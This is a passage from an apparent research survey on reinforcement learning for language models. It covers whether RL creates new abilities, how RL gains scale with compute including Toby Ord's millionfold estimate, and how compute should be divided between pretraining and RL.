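Newer experiments with random rewards rule out memorized test problems as the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different stages of its training and gave each one 500 steps of RL on newly generated arithmetic problems.

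Reinforcement learning hardly improved a copy of the model saved after 34 billion tokens of pretraining, whether the rewards were correct or random. At the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, the model still solved only 2.5% of the problems. Training it from there with correct rewards raised its accuracy by 79.5 points on average, while random rewards added 4.3. After another 5 billion tokens of mid-training on selected text, the model started at 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average. This last result is unstable, because half of the eight runs produced the gain, and the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve copies saved during mid-training.

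Mao and colleagues tested whether the better copy learned more only because it produced better attempts to learn from. They trained two copies on the same attempts with the same random rewards. The copy from the start of mid-training gained 4.5 or 13.7 points on average, depending on which copy had written the attempts, while the copy from the end of pretraining gained 0.6 or 2.9. The difference therefore came partly from the models themselves.

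Two other copies both solved 3.5% of the problems before RL, but after RL with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. Models with the same low score can therefore differ greatly in how prepared they are for RL, and a run that succeeds with little training may depend on pretraining that the earlier score doesn't reflect. Mao and colleagues caution that the improvement could be shallow, for example if the model only became more reliable at producing answers it could already work out.

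### Learning after hundreds of steps of failure

The clearest case of RL going beyond the starting model is in *RL Grokking Recipe*, by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025). They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, into a small programming language that could not have been in any model's pretraining data. In one family of puzzles, a program must accept tapes that contain a given colour pattern. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. If its true success rate had been above about 0.02%, it would very probably have solved at least one.

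Ordinary RL failed because every attempt earned zero reward, so Sun and colleagues began by giving partial credit for each test case a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions, but it gave the model a starting point for the next stage, which rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps of that stage, the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose suddenly, and it ended up solving nearly all of them.

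Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, so the warm-up and the long plateau took roughly 420,000 attempts on 742 training puzzles. That is less than a tenth as many attempts as R1-Zero made, but the model learned to solve only one narrow kind of puzzle. A model that had to learn a thousand such skills separately would need about 80 times as many attempts as R1-Zero, unless learning one skill made the next easier.

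Such transfer is possible but unreliable. Training first on puzzles about matching repeated patterns prepared the model for this family, while training on equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not. On a harder family, the model never reached a complete solution, even with partial credit. Teaching an ability the base model lacks may therefore require more compute, a suitable sequence of easier tasks, or something that current methods don't provide.

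In 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues published ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, which was also motivated by the idea that longer RL might reveal abilities that short runs miss. According to Sun and colleagues, it helped a model solve more problems on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically puzzles about shapes formed from letters. They also note that such evidence often comes from training on large, mixed collections of problems, which makes it hard to identify what the model learned and why. Their own experiment is easier to interpret but much further from ordinary work.

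### Combining skills

A model may know two skills separately but be unable to use them together. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with functions that transform strings. A model that can predict the effect of each function must work out what happens when one is applied to the output of the other. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RL can teach combinations of skills that are new to the model. They also dispute the conclusion, which many researchers had drawn from pass@k, that models learn no new skills during RL.

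*Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit to this by training models on chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. RL greatly improved performance on chains of three to five problems when the earlier supervised training included chains of two. It brought no improvement when that training included only single problems, although the model had the individual skills. One possible reason for the disagreement is that the starting models differed in how often they combined the skills correctly, since RL can reinforce a combination only after the model has produced it.

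*OMEGA* (2025), an earlier project also led by Sun, found that after RL, models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills but almost always failed on problems that needed two of them together. Sun and colleagues later got a much better result in programming. They used RL to train a model on six separate kinds of problem that involved writing simulations of bouncing balls. Before RL, the model almost never solved problems that combined these kinds, such as a moving box with gravity, but afterwards it solved 60% to 70% of them. They suggest that programs are easier to combine because a model can join two pieces of code, whereas a mathematics problem may need a new idea to connect its parts.

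Training on tasks that combine skills helps considerably. *Composition-RL* (2026) merged pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On unseen chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after training on the merged problems and 40.3% after training on the originals. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. These are average accuracies, so they don't show that the base model could never have solved the chains. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills carried over less well to combinations. Developers who want a model to combine skills may therefore do better with a smaller number of tasks that each require several skills than with a large number of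 simple ones.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tracked what models learned during RL on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, the models could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with structures they had not practised. They learned balanced expressions first and continued to struggle with some deeply nested ones. An overall pass@k score would hide this pattern, because it counts how many problems the model solves without showing which kinds of solution it has learned.

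None of these experiments shows RL producing a completely new method. In the bouncing-ball tests, the model still failed almost every time on problems that needed a different approach, such as finding starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path forever. *OMEGA* found the same in mathematics.

### RL on unfinished base models

The effects of pretraining and RL are easier to separate when researchers control both. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Rachit Bansal and colleagues at Harvard pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to copies saved along the way. For a copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. It also raised pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. When they first fine-tuned the model on written solutions to the same problems and then applied RL, accuracy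 still improved but pass@32 fell slightly. They suggest that the written solutions, rather than RL, keep the model from exploring.

This is weaker evidence of new abilities than it appears. A model with a 2% chance of solving each problem on each attempt would already have a pass@32 of 48%, so RL could raise pass@32 considerably just by making existing successes more frequent. Yue and colleagues found that some base models overtook their RL-trained versions only after far more than 32 attempts. They also found narrower coverage in mathematics models that were trained with RL directly after pretraining, so prior fine-tuning on written solutions can't be the only cause.

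Fine-tuning before RL doesn't always narrow coverage either. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* reports that fine-tuning OLMo3-7B on puzzles raised pass@32 on a set of hard mathematics problems by 7 points, and RL then added 6 more. RL also made the model less likely to propose a hypothesis or backtrack. An extra reward for unusual correct solutions restored both behaviors and raised the score another 7 points, to 36%. So whether RL narrows a model's abilities depends partly on what the developer rewards.

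Results from early in pretraining also varied from run to run. For copies pretrained on 4 to 10 billion tokens, *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (2026), an earlier version of the study, reports the best of four runs. Some of the other runs earned similar rewards in training but barely improved on the test. In those runs, the model had apparently learned something that worked on the training problems but didn't carry over to the test.

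It is clearer that the gains from RL depend on pretraining data. On harder competition problems, RL improved the original model only modestly. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to its pretraining made the gains from RL much larger. Using a larger model with 4 billion parameters instead raised scores both before and after RL, but barely changed the gain from RL. Relevant pretraining text may therefore help RL succeed in a new field more than a larger model would.

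### When rare successes have to follow one another

Much of the dispute depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Given unlimited attempts, random typing would eventually solve any problem, so every ability would count as existing if k in pass@k were high enough. With too few attempts, an ability that the model rarely shows looks absent. A model that succeeds about 2% of the time could still fail 128 times in a row.

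Long tasks make this problem worse, because errors compound. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a five-step task. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes the task 0.24% of the time. If RL raises the rate for each step to 70%, it completes the task 17% of the time. They treat the first case as practically unsolvable, though 128 attempts would include at least one success 27% of the time. The contrast is much sharper for tasks with more steps.

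| Steps in the task | Success rate at 90% per step | Success rate at 99% per step | pass@256 at 90% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 73% |
| 200 | 7 in 10 billion | 13% | 2 in 10 million |

RL improves each step by the same amount in every row, but by the pass@256 test it has brought out an existing ability in the 50-step task and created a new one in the 200-step task. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't correct them, so it exaggerates the effect for an agent that can. It also assumes that the model can already identify the right steps.

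Wang, Li and colleagues tested the idea with invented algebraic systems. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. After RL, 22.6% of the chains that a model had never solved in 128 attempts had a success rate of at least 12.5%, and the average success rate on these was about 60%. A model's success on the individual steps was a good predictor of its success on the whole chain. Some Llama and Gemma models also got worse at operations they had mastered, which agrees with the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found.

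Most of these experiments are also tiny compared with commercial RL runs. The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues used about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero. Grok 4's RL run was probably hundreds of times larger than R1-Zero's in GPU-hours. In the Manufactoria experiment, the plateau alone lasted about 450 steps, so a run of that length could have ended just before the model began to succeed. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more RL would give a model abilities that its base model lacks, and suggest that multi-turn interaction with an environment might do so. Their results are good evidence about short runs on mathematics and programming problems, but weak evidence that RL is limited in the same way at frontier scale.

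Developers mainly need to know whether RL can produce an ability at an affordable cost. That looks feasible when the model can already perform most of the steps and the environment can reward partial progress. In that case, RL may need relatively few tasks, even if the base model has never completed one. When a task needs a method the model never tries, more attempts with a pass-or-fail reward don't help, and the small data requirements measured on familiar mathematics problems don't apply.

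## How quickly do gains shrink as reinforcement learning is scaled up?

When a developer keeps training one model on one set of tasks, the gains soon shrink. In one run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the first half of the compute brought about 93% of the improvement possible with that setup, and the second half about 5%. A developer can get past such a limit by changing the model, the tasks or the training method, so returns at the frontier are much harder to estimate. Toby Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that RL compute must grow a millionfold to match the improvement from 100 times more pretraining. Under other plausible assumptions, the figure is a thousandfold.

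### One model and one set of problems

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used over 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how performance grows with RL compute. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems and kept another 1,000 for testing. Every 100 steps, they measured the model's pass rate, which was the share of correct answers over 16 attempts at each test problem. Using more compute meant repeating the same training problems more times. The longest run took about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero, though on newer chips and with a far smaller model.

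The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = start + (A − start) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far and "start" is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, because the denominator is then 2. B controls how steeply the curve rises around that point.

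For the 100,000-hour run, A was 64.5%, B was 1.70 and C_mid was 10,909 GPU-hours. With those values, the formula gives the following gains.

| GPU-hours | Share of the possible gain | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6,250 | 28.0% | – |
| 12,500 | 55.8% | 27.8 points |
| 25,000 | 80.4% | 24.6 points |
| 50,000 | 93.0% | 12.6 points |
| 100,000 | 97.7% | 4.7 points |
| 200,000 | 99.3% | 1.6 points |

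Going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 13 times as much when B is 1.70. This model therefore learned most of what it could from these problems over little more than one order of magnitude of compute.

Khatri and colleagues also tested whether the early part of a run predicts the rest. They fitted the S-curve to results from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 64.5%. The model leveled off at about 65%. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 100% on the same data. When they left out the results from before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave 74%, while the S-curve still gave 64.5%.

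The test was easier than it sounds because the model had already made 93% of its possible gain at 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving only the last few percent to forecast. A second large run used Llama-4 Scout, a bigger model that activates only part of its network for each token. The researchers forecast its results at 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000, by which time the model had made about 90% of its gain. These experiments show that developers can predict where a curve will level off once it has started to flatten, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone could predict the result of a large run from its first 1%.

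### What raises the ceiling

The ceiling belongs to a particular setup, and several changes raised it.

| Setup | C_mid, GPU-hours | B | Ceiling | Extra compute to go from 10% to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8-billion-parameter model | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% | 10 times |
| Longer rollouts, about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% | 10 times |
| Larger batches, 2,048 attempts instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% | 13 times |
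| Larger model, Llama-4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% | 14 times |
| Programming results from a run on mathematics and programming | 1,675 | 1.09 | 61.5% | 56 times |

Longer rollouts and larger batches each raised the performance ceiling by 3.5 points but needed more than four times as much compute to reach the halfway point. Both did worse than the standard recipe at first and overtook it later, so a developer who compared them in a short run would have picked the standard recipe, which has the lower ceiling. The larger model did better still, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

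Some ceilings come from technical faults. The software that generates the rollouts and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is sensitive to the difference. Calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 52% to 61%. Once the recipe included other improvements, removing this fix hardly changed the smaller model's ceiling. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours because too many attempts ran past the length limit.

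Gains may also shrink because a model runs out of useful problems. As it improves, fewer problems remain that it solves only some of the time. The ceiling rose when Khatri and colleagues permanently removed each problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time. The experiment didn't test whether new, harder problems would raise the ceiling further, which a developer would need to know when deciding whether to buy more tasks.

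### Power laws from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Tan and colleagues studied the effect of model size more systematically, with seven Qwen2.5 models. They measured the failure rate on 500 unseen mathematics problems and found that it falls as a power of the compute:

failure rate = constant × compute^(−k)

The exponent k grows with the number of parameters N, but only up to a limit:

k = K_max ÷ (1 + N_0 ÷ N)

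In the fit to each model's own training curve, the largest possible exponent for the base models, K_max, was 0.135. N_0, the size at which a model would have half that exponent, was 13.1 billion parameters. The next table converts the exponents into terms that are easier to picture.

| Model size | k | Fall in failures from 10 times more RL compute | Compute increase needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|
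| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% | 2.5 million times |
| 14 billion | 0.070 | 15% | 21,000 times |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% | 1,400 times |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% | 430 times |

Ten times more compute would reduce failures by at most 27%, however large the model. The last column extends the fitted lines far beyond the data, so it illustrates the slopes and isn't a forecast.

Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 32 billion parameters and correctly predicted the exponent of the 72-billion-parameter model. They also predicted the later part of individual runs from the earlier part. Llama 3 models followed the same formula with lower exponents. The fitted values imply that ten times more compute reduces failures by about 16% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 21% for the comparable Qwen model. The quality of the base model therefore affects both where RL starts and how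 much a developer gains from extra RL compute.

Repeating a set of problems up to 25 times did no significant harm in these experiments. Within that range, a model's progress along the curve depends on the total number of problems presented, counting repeats. If each batch of 2,048 attempts in the 100,000-hour run had 16 attempts per problem, the model went through its training set about 18 times on average. That is below 25, so overfitting probably doesn't explain why the run levelled off.

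The two studies' results can be reconciled, even though a power law in the failure rate has no ceiling below 100% success. A short stretch of an S-curve looks much like the straight line that a power law makes on logarithmic axes, and Tan and colleagues note in an appendix that their own curves are slightly S-shaped. A formula with a floor under the failure rate also fitted their data well, even when they used only the first 30% of each run. The power law probably describes the steep middle of training well but not the end, so forecasts that extend it to much longer runs will be too optimistic.

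### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

These experiments hold the model and the tasks fixed, while AI companies change both. Companies also rarely publish training curves, so Ord's November 2025 preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, relies on the few that OpenAI has shown.

The main evidence is a pair of charts from the launch of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. One plots o1's score on the AIME mathematics competition against the compute used for RL, and the other plots it against the compute used for inference, when the trained model thinks about each problem. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI removed their numbers, but a later version with labels confirmed Ord's reading that each axis covers a factor of about 100.

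Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, and more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord treats the second slope as half the first. The same improvement then takes twice as many orders of magnitude of RL compute:

- 10 times more RL compute is worth about 3 times more inference compute.
- 10,000 times more RL compute is worth about 100 times more inference compute.

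The second figure is rounded up. At 33 points per factor of 100, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times more RL compute. A chart from the launch of o3, the successor to o1, shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased by a factor of 10,000. At that rate, the same gain would take about 7,400 times more compute, which is closer to Ord's number.

Ord also compared how many tokens models need to reach the same scores. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 improved on o3 by a similar factor on tests of programming and science. That fits the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3, but Ord infers this increase from the pattern itself. The comparison between o1 and o3 is better evidence, though the models may also differ in other ways. One commenter on *How well does RL scale*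 objected that public comparisons mix changes in the base model, the later training and the test settings, and are too weak a basis for a stable law.

### From a hundredfold to a millionfold

To compare RL with pretraining, Ord takes the step between GPT generations as a unit. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies, one of board games by Andy Jones and one by Epoch AI, estimated that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute. Matching 1,000 times more inference takes twice as many orders of magnitude of RL, or 1,000,000 times more:

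100 × pretraining ≈ 1,000 × inference ≈ 1,000,000 × RL

Each link depends on an assumption:

- **The exchange rate between inference and training.** Ord assumes that the rate from the two earlier studies applies to today's reasoning models.
- **The exchange rate between RL and inference.** The slopes come mostly from a mathematics competition, and general ability may respond differently.
- **The straight line.** OpenAI's charts cover at most four orders of magnitude of RL compute, and the estimate needs six. Ord expects the line to be the middle of a longer S-curve, in which case it would eventually flatten.
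- **Substitution.** The calculation treats the three kinds of compute as different ways of buying the same improvement.

Ord calls the result an educated guess. It is very sensitive to the exchange rates because they are exponents. If the slopes are exactly as Ord reads them from the o1 charts and nothing else changes, the result falls from 1,000,000 to about 300,000.

Scaling up RL was nevertheless inexpensive at first, because developers started from almost nothing. Ord estimates that by November 2025 they had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. That advantage disappears as RL compute approaches pretraining compute. The October essay left room for one more tenfold increase before scaling became expensive, and the November version for perhaps a hundredfold increase.

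### Why a constant handicap doesn't flatten the curve

Ord wrote that the millionfold figure fits the small amount of information in each reward. A commenter on *How well does RL scale* replied that this can't explain the slope. Suppose a model's score rises with the logarithm of its training compute:

score = a + b × log10(C)

Now suppose RL needs 10,000 times more compute than pretraining for everything it teaches. C becomes C ÷ 10,000, and the formula becomes

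score = (a − 4b) + b × log10(C)

The whole curve is lower by 4b, but its slope is still b. With a constant handicap, RL needs more compute to reach a given score, but multiplying the compute by 100 still adds 2b. The slope becomes shallower only if RL gets less efficient as training continues.

The commenter suggested three reasons why gains might shrink as reinforcement learning is scaled up. A model that is nearly always right learns less from each attempt. It may also overfit to its training tasks, and its rollouts tend to get longer, so each reward takes more compute.

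The last effect, longer rollouts, is the easiest to calculate. During R1-Zero's training, the average rollout length grew roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If rollout length is proportional to the number of steps so far, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times more compute allows only ten times more steps. More generally, if length grows as the number of steps to the power g, compute grows as the number of steps to the power g + 1.

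If improvement depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, this effect alone halves the slope. A gain that takes 100 times more compute in pretraining would then take 10,000 times more in RL, well short of a million. Ord accepted that the information argument has the wrong mathematical form to explain the whole difference, but pointed out that growing rollouts could explain all of it if inference compute were worth as much as pretraining compute, rather than less.

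Longer rollouts are partly how the model gets better, but the calculation includes them only as extra compute. Khatri and colleagues forced their model to stop thinking after 10,000 to 12,000 tokens in most runs, which limited the compute used per rollout. When they allowed longer rollouts, performance leveled off at a higher point. Capping the length makes performance rise faster with compute but may lower final performance.

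The commenter guessed that RL scales worse than pretraining by a power of 1.5 to 2, whereas Ord's figures imply a power of 3. On that guess, 100 times more pretraining is worth 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL. Part of the reasoning was that while RL runs were small, adding compute was cheaper than making more tasks, so developers probably trained for longer on data that was too narrow. As RL gets more expensive, better tasks become a better use of money, and the scaling slope should recover. The prices described earlier support this, since the compute for training on a task already seems to cost more than most tasks do. But the estimate is still a guess and isn't based on a fitted curve.

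### What longer thinking can't replace

Another commenter on *How well does RL scale* questioned whether RL and inference can replace each other at all. More thinking time improves a model only up to some limit. GPT-5 with a very large inference budget is much better than GPT-4 with the same budget, so the extra training must have raised that limit. For tasks beyond a model's limit, no amount of inference matches the effect of RL, so an exchange rate between the two is meaningless.

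Ord agreed that RL lets models make good use of longer reasoning and argued that most of RL's benefit comes from this. When Anthropic turned a base model into a reasoning model, it scored only slightly higher than the base model when both used the same number of tokens. Most of the gain came from reasoning about 30 times longer. RL is a one-time cost for developers, but longer reasoning makes every use of the model more expensive for users.

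Both points can be true. The exchange rate is reasonable for problems that a model can already solve some of the time, like those on AIME, where more or longer attempts help. We can infer little from it about long projects that the earlier model could never have finished. Gains on such projects may be the main reason to scale RL, and a chart of AIME scores doesn't show them.

### Thin data and better recipes

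Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's argument about inference but recommends treating the 10,000-fold figure with caution. The slopes come from a few points on charts without numbers, and outsiders don't know exactly how OpenAI trained the models. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when it trained o1 and o3, because RL was a small part of the total cost. Since then, developers have probably improved their algorithms and tasks, and much of the new RL compute has gone to subjects other than mathematics and programming.

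Epoch AI points to experiments by Khatri and colleagues, in which the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as a GRPO recipe with each tenfold increase in compute. If frontier developers had made the same progress since o1, a tenfold increase in RL compute would now help as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, and Ord's factor of a million would shrink to a thousand. This reading is optimistic because the experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's runs and the GRPO recipe was the one that became unstable. A steeper curve also reaches its ceiling sooner unless the ceiling rises too.

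The cost of longer reasoning may be temporary as well. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold per year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Even with GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. This makes existing abilities cheaper to use but doesn't change how much RL compute the next improvement takes.

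The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, nobody had independently checked Ord's whole chain of numbers. The Unjournal, which organizes public evaluations of research, was considering doing so. It also mentions a newer method, BroRL, which increases the number of attempts at each problem and seems to keep improving models past the point where earlier runs plateaued. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues found that with a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, adding attempts eventually stops helping.

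The table shows how far the millionfold figure moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | RL increase worth 100 times more pretraining |
|---|---|
| Ord's estimate | 1,000,000 times |
| RL slope exactly as Ord reads it from the o1 charts | About 300,000 times |
| Inference worth as much as pretraining, per order of magnitude | 10,000 times |
| The commenter's guess, a power of 1.5 to 2 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
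| RL slope twice as steep as in Ord's estimate | 1,000 times |

Even at the lowest figure, RL needs ten times the increase that pretraining needs for the same general improvement. A range from a thousand to a million is too wide for a precise forecast, and more readings of the o1 and o3 charts won't narrow it. Narrowing it would take RL training runs at several frontier-scale budgets, with the same base model, the same limit on thinking time and a broad set of tests.

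## How should compute be divided between pretraining and reinforcement learning?

A formula fitted to experiments with small chess models gives RL about 20% to 28% of the total compute, rising with the budget. The first reasoning models used about 1%. A theoretical model of the training stages also gives pretraining the most compute, but its best RL share falls again once the budget is large enough. Neither result gives a percentage that a frontier developer could simply adopt. The finding that better pretraining makes RL work better is more dependable, and it also holds for a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model and a 30-billion-parameter programming model.

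### Why the historical share is a poor guide

RL's share of compute was small for practical reasons, such as exploitable reward models and too few tasks with reliable checkers, so it doesn't follow that 1% was the best share.

A simple calculation helps to explain what the best share depends on. Suppose a model's score rises with the logarithm of the compute in each stage:

score = a × log10(pretraining compute) + b × log10(RL compute)

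Here a is the number of points the model gains from ten times more pretraining, and b is the number it gains from ten times more RL. If the total compute is fixed, the score is highest when

RL share = b ÷ (a + b)

If a is 20 points and b is 5, the best RL share is 20%. A developer who moves from 1% to 10% gains 5 points from more RL and loses only 0.8 from less pretraining. Moving from 10% to 20% adds a net 0.5 points, and at 40% the score is lower than at 10%. A share far below the best one therefore lowers the score substantially, but small deviations hardly matter.

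The same formula turns the exchange rates from the previous section into shares.

| RL increase worth 100 times more pretraining | Best RL share |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 40% |
| 10,000 times | 33% |
| 1,000,000 times (Ord's estimate) | 25% |

Even Ord's estimate, which is pessimistic about RL, implies that a quarter of the compute should go to RL, because tenfold increases in RL take little compute while RL is small. For 1% to be the best share, a tenfold increase in pretraining would have to be worth as much as 99 successive tenfold increases in RL.

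The calculation assumes that returns stay logarithmic and that pretraining doesn't affect how much a model gains from RL. Testing the second assumption takes many runs with different amounts of pretraining and RL, which is too expensive with large language models.

### The chess experiments

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) made such a test practical by using chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Their models write each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of only 81, and a program can check every move exactly. The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. The full collection had 54 billion tokens.

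For post-training, they collected 156,000 puzzles, each with a single correct sequence of moves. They used 33,000 for supervised fine-tuning, which taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. These reasoning traces contain only chess moves. They used another 62,300 puzzles for RL, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

Shen and colleagues ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Each training step used 256 puzzles with eight attempts at each, and runs lasted 1,000 to 5,000 steps, or about 2 to 10 million attempts per run. For the 50-million-parameter model, 2,000 steps took only about 160 GPU-hours. The researchers measured compute in FLOP and included the compute used by a reference model in the RL total.

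They then looked for the split that gave the best score at each total budget. A developer with a fixed budget can pretrain for longer and do less RL, or stop pretraining early and do more. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best split's RL share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. At small budgets, starting RL earlier did not make up for the weaker starting model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that RL can improve a language model early in pretraining, but more pretraining may still be a better use of compute at that point.

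The best RL share rose from 5% to 32% partly because the model was kept at 20 million parameters. A model that small gains less and less from additional games, so RL becomes the better use of extra compute. A developer with a larger budget would normally train a larger model too. When Shen and colleagues also used their fitted formula to choose the model size, the best RL share rose more slowly. It was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model was best, and about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model was.

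These percentages are approximate because the predicted score barely changes near the best split, as in the simple calculation. The upward trend is more certain, since the whole range of nearly optimal shares rose as the budget grew.

### How pretraining changes the gains from RL

The fitted formula is a joint scaling law for the two stages:

score after RL = f(pretraining loss) + g(model size, pretraining tokens) × log10(RL compute ÷ 10^20 FLOP)

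Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts human games it hasn't seen. The first term, f, is the score the model reaches with 10^20 FLOP of RL, and it rises as the loss falls. The second term, g, is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

Pretraining loss predicted the results after RL very well, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10^20. It predicted the score before RL less precisely. This agrees with the finding by Mao and colleagues that two models with the same low score can differ greatly in how much they gain from RL. A developer deciding whether a base model is ready for RL may learn more from its loss on relevant text than from its current score.

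RL also improved performance more in models with more pretraining. Shen and colleagues refitted the law four times, leaving out one model size each time. In these fits, ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points. A model that gains 5 points from ten times as much RL compute would gain almost 7 if it had been pretrained on ten times as many games. These figures are for puzzles of intermediate difficulty, because the stronger models were already close to their limit on the easy ones.

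The law predicted runs it wasn't fitted to fairly well. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points when the researchers left out one run at a time, and the error was 4.8 points when they left out every run with the 680-million-parameter model. That model is only 3.4 times the size of the next largest, so predictions for models thousands of times larger would be much less reliable.

The formula also favours RL at very large budgets. In it, the benefit of more pretraining runs out as loss nears its minimum, while the score keeps rising with every tenfold increase in RL compute. Real RL gains level off, as the S-curves of Khatri and colleagues show, which is why Shen and colleagues call their law a local approximation. Only the 20-million-parameter models were trained long enough to show where they would level off. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with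 lower pretraining loss.

### When the model gets sixteen attempts

All these shares are for accuracy on the first attempt. RL improved pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right, much less. The 20-million-parameter model improved quickly at first and then slowly. The larger models hardly improved, and some got slightly worse. Using compute for more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than using it for RL. A developer who can generate many answers and check which one is right should therefore devote less compute to RL than one who needs the first answer to be right.

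To find out why, Shen and colleagues examined the probabilities the model gave each legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that were already likely. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave a wrong move about 95% probability. During RL, the correct move became the most likely, but a different wrong move also stayed likely. Exaggerating the existing differences in probability would not produce this pattern, so RL did more than make the model more confident.

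The choice of puzzles may also have held pass@16 down, since 70% of the RL puzzles came from the two easiest of five difficulty levels. Problem difficulty mattered a great deal in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025), which pretrained models with 100 million parameters on generated arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, RL improved first-attempt accuracy but never pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on problems harder than those in pretraining.

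Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial model whose average score and best result from several attempts both improved during RL on software engineering tasks. Cursor never trained on the same task twice and used more of the harder tasks later in the run, whereas the chess runs went through their puzzles between 4 and 21 times. Either difference could explain the better result, but Cursor didn't test them separately. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes the improvement in both measures as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems, but it could also mean that rare successes became more common.

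### Mathematics and programming

Shen and colleagues repeated part of their study with ordinary language. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and saved 14 copies along the way, the earliest after 10 billion tokens. They gave each copy the same supervised fine-tuning, then up to 3,000 steps of RL on 24,900 mathematics problems. Copies with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute again grew with the number of pretraining tokens. These results support the two relationships in the scaling law, but because the experiment used only one model size, it doesn't show how to divide compute between pretraining and RL for mathematics.

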